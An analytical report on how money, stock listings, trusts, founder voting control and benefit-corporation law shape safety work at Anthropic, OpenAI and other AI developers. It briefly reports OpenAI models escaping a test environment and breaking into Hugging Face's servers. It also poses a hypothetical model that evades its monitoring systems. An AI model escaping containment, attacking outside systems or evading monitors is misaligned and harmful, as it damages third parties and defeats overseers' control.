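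Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Giving them up makes his sincerity easier to believe, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead.

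Coxon's account is good evidence that competition worries people inside a rich company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had cut any safety work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He believed Anthropic was trying its best and stayed, while Coxon left. Neither mentioned a lack of funds. If Hubinger is right that there is no plan yet, money can pay for people to look for one but can't guarantee they will find it in time.

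Anthropic's relations with its former allies also soured as the listing approached. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human involvement. They objected to the speed and direction of the research, and could have done so whether or not the company was listed.

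Former employees described a problem more closely connected to money, which is that Anthropic has sometimes struggled to preserve its original culture as it has grown. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, but it now employs more than 5,000 people. Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company", according to Huamani. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

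Job advertisements give some idea of how growth changes a company. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Openings are an imperfect guide to staffing, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. The figures don't show that safety teams are shrinking, but if salespeople become a larger share of staff, safety teams could have less influence in arguments about release dates.

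### What developers spend on safety

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for safety spending across the industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made what she called a "rough estimate" of staff numbers in March, and Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her main results. The table also includes the one figure for computing power that Anthropic has disclosed.

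| What the figure measures | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4% | An outsider's count, with no shared definition of safety work |
| Safety staff at OpenAI alone | About 200 | The same |
| Safety staff at xAI alone | Two or three | The same |
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research computing power | About 6% | One week in July, using the company's own definition |
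| Safety's share of any developer's budget | No comparable figure | Anthropic gave investors no amount |

The share of a laboratory's staff working on safety can depend heavily on which work counts as safety. Suppose a laboratory with 5,000 employees has 100 people studying whether models deceive their users, 150 testing for dangerous abilities, 250 watching for misuse and 300 protecting its computers from theft. Safety staff make up 2 percent of the total if only the first group counts and 16 percent if all four do. Counting published papers isn't much better, because a company can keep useful safety research secret and publish work that does little to reduce risk.

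Olson's count leaves only about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. At the end of November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. Either this was a huge increase in safety staff, or many of these employees will work on security, or the March count was too narrow. The move is still the clearest example of a developer shifting staff towards safety soon after receiving a large sum. Anthropic announced it 11 days after the listing, but also less than a month after METR reported how much the company's research had sped up, so the money may not have been the reason.

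Staff numbers are also a poor measure of a safety team's power to delay a model. A team of ten that can stop a release may protect the public better than a team of 200 that can only write reports about it.

### Grades for listed and private developers

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, when Anthropic was still private. The highest possible score is 4.3.

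| Developer | Ownership in early June 2026 | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Private | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent (Alphabet) | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Listed | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed parent (Alibaba) | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Private parent (SpaceX) | D | F | 0.65 |
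| DeepSeek | Private | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Private | No grade | F | 0.33 |

The four listed developers have an average grade of 1.27, and the five private ones average 1.28. The private group includes both the highest-graded and lowest-graded companies, so ownership is a poor guide to a developer's grade. Among the leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI did better than Google DeepMind and Meta. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both founded by people worried about AI risk, which could explain the difference regardless of their investors.

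Nationality and size also complicate the comparison. The reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. A large company can more easily employ people to write policies and answer the institute's questionnaire. Companies also score higher for publishing information, so one that works carefully but quietly will get a lower grade than it deserves. Alphabet's shareholders mostly own an advertising business, so Google DeepMind is a weak test of how investors treat a listed company that sells little except AI.

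The grades give one reason to doubt that stock market rules make developers more open about safety. On information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a B-. Meta received a D+, although it has filed public accounts since 2012. Securities law requires a company to disclose what matters to its shareholders, and an AI safety test may matter little to the shareholders of a company that earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic wrote far more about AI risk in its prospectus because AI is its whole business.

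Changes in grades since the previous edition are more informative than the averages, because a company's nationality and founding purpose stay the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both raised or were promised record sums in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic's grade did not change and OpenAI's fell slightly. xAI raised $20 billion in January and gained a much richer parent in February. Its grade fell from a D to an F, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Patient money also does little for safety if the people who control it don't want to spend it on safety. DeepSeek received a failing grade too, although its founder's hedge fund financed its early years and it had no venture investors to please.

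Meta was the only company whose grade improved, and the reviewers credited its more detailed safety framework. Several developers published fuller frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached, which suggests regulation had some effect, though Meta may have had other reasons. The changes between the two sets of expert judgements are small, and Future of Life Institute reviewers can use their own discretion when weighing the evidence, so a move from a D to a D+ could partly reflect more lenient grading.

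### OpenAI's safety staff before and after money tightened

OpenAI reorganised much of its safety work in 2026, mostly before its fundraising trouble began in September. In February it disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team, which had existed for 16 months, and gave the members other jobs, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). In July it merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) describes his departure as one in a long series of similar ones.

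The clearest reported link between finance and safety staffing came at the end of July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to the newspaper, the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that nobody appeared to have lost their job. Separate leaders took over biological risks and cybersecurity, so no single team had a view of all the risks any longer.

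OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had strong leaders for each type of risk, all reporting to its new head of safety. If the newspaper's account is right, the prospect of a listing affected how OpenAI organised safety work before it had any public shareholders. But moving people between teams saves little money, and one might have expected a company that wanted to reassure investors after the Hugging Face attack to keep a prominent safety team.

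Around the start of October, with the funding round under way, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job.

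Neither side described the dismissals as a way to save money, and three people would be only about 1.5 percent of the roughly 200 safety staff in Olson's count. The damage could be larger if other researchers became afraid to speak to outside evaluators, a fear the three expressed in their letter.

On 16 November, while the round was still unfinished, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will examine the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of the funding argument, but a company can invite outside assessors at little expense and still cut its own staff.

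By early December there appeared to be no report of OpenAI cutting safety staff because it was short of money. But the company had been struggling to raise funds for only about three months, and outsiders may hear about such cuts late. Microsoft cut its ethics team from 30 people to seven in October 2022, and the public learned of it only the following March, after the last seven had lost their jobs too.

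## Whether trusts, founder votes and benefit-corporation law can replace investor patience

When Microsoft broke up its ethics team, no one with a duty to the public had the power to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some of that power to people who are supposed to protect the public, not the shareholders. A patient investor helps a careful developer by supplying money and by not voting to force a change of course. A trust or a founder's special share can stop other shareholders from forcing that change, but it doesn't supply money.

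### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four directors. The seven founders elect the other three through a special share they hold jointly, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote but no right to profits. The owners of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9 percent, and strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. Under Anthropic's filing, employees other than the founders also vote on a few limited matters.

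The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the special share votes in line with the ordinary shares. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

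*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The founders' vote now decides who fills that seat. Going public therefore took formal power from Anthropic's venture investors without giving much to its new shareholders.

| Action | Who can take it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
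| Elect or remove four directors | The trustees | Employees may get the final say on one of the four |
| Elect or remove the other three | The founders | Most of them have to agree |
| Dissolve the trust | All seven founders, with a majority of voting shareholders | Any one founder can refuse |
| Sue to enforce the trust's rules | The trustees, the company, the founders' group or large shareholders | Shareholders need 10% of the votes, held for a year |
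| Sue over the balance between profit and public benefit | A shareholder with about $2 million of shares | Courts usually defer to directors |

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve it for independent directors, but the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from that requirement, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

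Suppose the trustees want to replace all four of their directors for approving a dangerous release. They can replace three, but the employees vote to keep the designated director. That director and the three chosen by the founders still form a majority, so the founders and employees would have defeated the trust without having to dissolve it.

Much also depends on who the trustees are. They choose their own successors, and in October they included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of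 those individuals".

### How founders and shareholders could end the trust

Investors have always had a way to override the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original rules, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not disclose how large that majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew about it would avoid upsetting them.

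Outsiders could not check the trust's rules until shortly before the listing. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, still described them as undisclosed on 22 October. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later.

Dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR. Any one founder can block it, so the trust is much safer from an ordinary shareholder revolt, but it has little protection if the founders unite against it. Harvard legal scholar Roberto Tallarita warned that employees might side with the founders. Employees' shares are worth more than twice what investors bought in the listing, though some may not carry votes yet. Venture funds and other early investors would probably join them if they thought the trust was lowering the share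 price.

### A three-month delay, step by step

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in October, and analysts expect fourth-quarter revenue of $30 billion. In September the safety team finds that the model sometimes evades the systems that monitor it, and asks for three more months of tests. Without the new model, revenue will be only $26 billion.

Dario Amodei, as chief executive, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide first. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's safety policy these two make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company should respond to it. The structure works best if they accept the delay, since they don't need any shareholder's approval and the company can withstand the consequences. Anthropic misses the forecast and its share price may fall, but outside shareholders can't vote out the directors without the founders'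 help, and the company's cash would easily cover the lost sales.

If the two executives refuse, the safety team has to turn to the board, which can overrule them and dismiss the chief executive. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on a release. The directors might not hear about the disagreement until the model was on sale.

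As an exception, Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the model adds little to the danger already created by other companies' AI. Executives worried about a competitor are likely to make this argument, so the rule covers some of the most concerning cases. They could avoid this requirement by arguing instead that Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough.

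If the dispute reaches the board, the trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three. However, one of the trust's seats was empty in late October, leaving three directors on each side. The charter in force earlier that month let the chief executive break ties, according to loops. If that rule still applied, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie over an appeal against his own decision.

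The trustees can't order the delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They can advise the directors or replace them, but finding new directors could easily take longer than the three months in dispute.

Shareholders who dislike the outcome cannot easily challenge it afterwards. To enforce the trust's rules in court, an investor or group needs 10 percent of the relevant votes, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. They must have held those votes for at least a year and keep them until the case ends. Someone who bought on the first day of trading could not sue until November 2027.

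Anthropic's structure therefore protects a cautious chief executive from impatient shareholders much more than it protects a cautious safety team from an impatient chief executive. As a partial remedy, Sharma suggests requiring a company to say in advance who can pause a release and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrode it would have to record their reasons before the model came out.

### What benefit-corporation law adds

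Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have much less freedom to sacrifice profit than directors of a public benefit corporation. Gadinis (2026) cites a July ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that ordinary directors must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' money against other people's interests. A long delay can also benefit shareholders if it prevents an expensive disaster. The legal difference matters most when a test protects only outsiders, because directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can admit that the test will never pay for itself.

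Benefit-corporation law allows directors to be careful but does little to require it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders, and gives this as a reason for creating the trust. In Delaware, a shareholder with $2 million of shares in a listed benefit corporation, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, can sue over directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others. But the court will normally uphold an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. A board could therefore win whether it delayed the model for three months or released it at once. People harmed by the model cannot sue over this duty.

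Few benefit corporations trade on the stock market. ABC News gives as examples the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and Veeva, which makes software for drug companies. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Veeva had been the largest, at about $40 billion. Anthropic listed at nearly 40 times that value.

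Veeva became a benefit corporation in 2021, eight years after it went public. Its research and development spending rose from about 20 percent of revenue in the financial year before the change to about 25 percent four years later. The change evidently didn't prevent long-term investment, but Veeva's research produces software it can sell, so its experience is weak evidence about whether a benefit corporation would fund tests that cost money and mainly benefit people outside the company.

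Allbirds, a shoe company, listed as a benefit corporation in 2021, selling its shares at $15. That status did not protect it from weak sales. By early 2024 it had cut jobs and closed stores, and its shares were trading below $1.

At the French food company Danone, the law protected the company's purpose but not its managers. In June 2020, more than 99 percent of shareholders' votes backed making it an *entreprise à mission*, a French form similar to a benefit corporation. Nine months later, after activist funds complained about its results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. Anthropic's founders are far safer from such a campaign, mainly because of their votes and the trust rather than benefit-corporation law.

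### OpenAI's stronger rules

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance mission and profit. The attorneys general can also take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, so enforcement does not depend entirely on investors or insiders.

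In the example of the three-month delay, OpenAI's safety team would start in a similar position. A group of employees assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. However, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such power.

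The people who would use OpenAI's power are less independent than Anthropic's trustees, because many of them sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced this problem by keeping Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, off the company's board. In September 2026 the nonprofit also appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

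The nonprofit also has a large financial interest. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake would be worth about $325 billion. A delay that lowered the valuation by 10 percent would cost it more than $32 billion that it could otherwise give away, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing from a similar fall in Anthropic's valuation.

OpenAI's old board also had full legal control in November 2023, but Altman was back within days because staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fortune (2026) compares that board with the one at Ben & Jerry's, which kept control of the ice cream maker's social mission after Unilever bought the company in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states sold pension investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. The legal scholar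 Jesse Fried told Fortune that the directors "could do whatever they wanted", whatever the damage to Unilever. But in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream despite the board's objections. In both cases the directors had the authority to make a decision, but other people controlled what they needed to carry it out.

### Founder control at Alphabet and Meta

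Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent at Meta. Both companies have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than the public gets. Neither company is a benefit corporation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | A trust | A nonprofit | Page and Brin | Zuckerberg |
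| What they gain if the company's value rises | Nothing | A larger endowment | Personal wealth | Personal wealth |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance profit and public benefit | Consider only the mission | Serve shareholders | Serve shareholders |

Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta let him keep funding virtual reality through years of heavy losses, when a chief executive without that control might have been dismissed. Supporters of founder control hope for this kind of patience. But Meta also cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, after its share price collapsed, even though other shareholders could not dismiss him. A founder with secure control can still respond to the share price when it affects pay, recruitment or pride.

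Control hasn't made these founders cautious about AI. In 2025 Brin told Google staff working on its Gemini models that the final race to human-level AI had begun and that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity, according to The New York Times. That September Zuckerberg said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. More powerful outside shareholders might have objected to the expense and slowed them down.

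Technology companies that have listed since 1980 with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures from Florida finance professor Jay Ritter reported by Lichtenberg. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, founders can insist on extra votes when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies may be the ones that get dual-class shares. The returns also don't show whether those companies invested more for the long term.

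Bradford Jordan, Soohyung Kim and Mark Liu addressed that question more directly in 2016. They found that dual-class companies had fewer short-term institutional shareholders than similar single-class companies and spent more on research relative to their size. But Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in 2009 that managers with many more votes than shares tended to make worse acquisitions and receive higher pay. Both findings are consistent with secure managers doing more of what they already wanted to do. The evidence supports the idea that founder control makes companies more patient, but it doesn't show that founder control makes them more cautious, because neither study measured harm to outsiders.

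Anthropic's founders have unusually few financial reasons to hurry, since each has promised to give away 80 percent of a stake worth more than $20 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 10 percent, a founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, $1.6 billion of it intended for charity. But a founder who expects that money to save lives may find losing it harder to accept than losing personal wealth.

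### What votes can't provide

Most employees have promised to give away much less, and they can leave. Anthropic has given them more influence over its board than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, but a falling share price could cost each of them millions of dollars. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told NPR that so much new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". An employee could still support a delay for moral reasons, or because a disaster would lower the price much further.

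A lower share price makes future pay more expensive too. Suppose Anthropic gives its staff $10 billion of new shares a year. It has to issue 100 million shares at $100 each, or 125 million at $80. The founders keep their 50.1 percent of the vote either way, but the other shareholders own less of the company at the lower price. If Anthropic issues fewer shares instead, a rival can offer Anthropic's best researchers more.

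Control over a company also cannot replace funding. Anthropic's founders could refuse to speed up a release to meet the revenue targets in Google's funding terms, but they could not use their votes to make Google pay. Anthropic now has enough money to ignore that kind of pressure for several years. OpenAI's nonprofit can dismiss every director of the company, but it can't make investors complete the $20 billion funding round.
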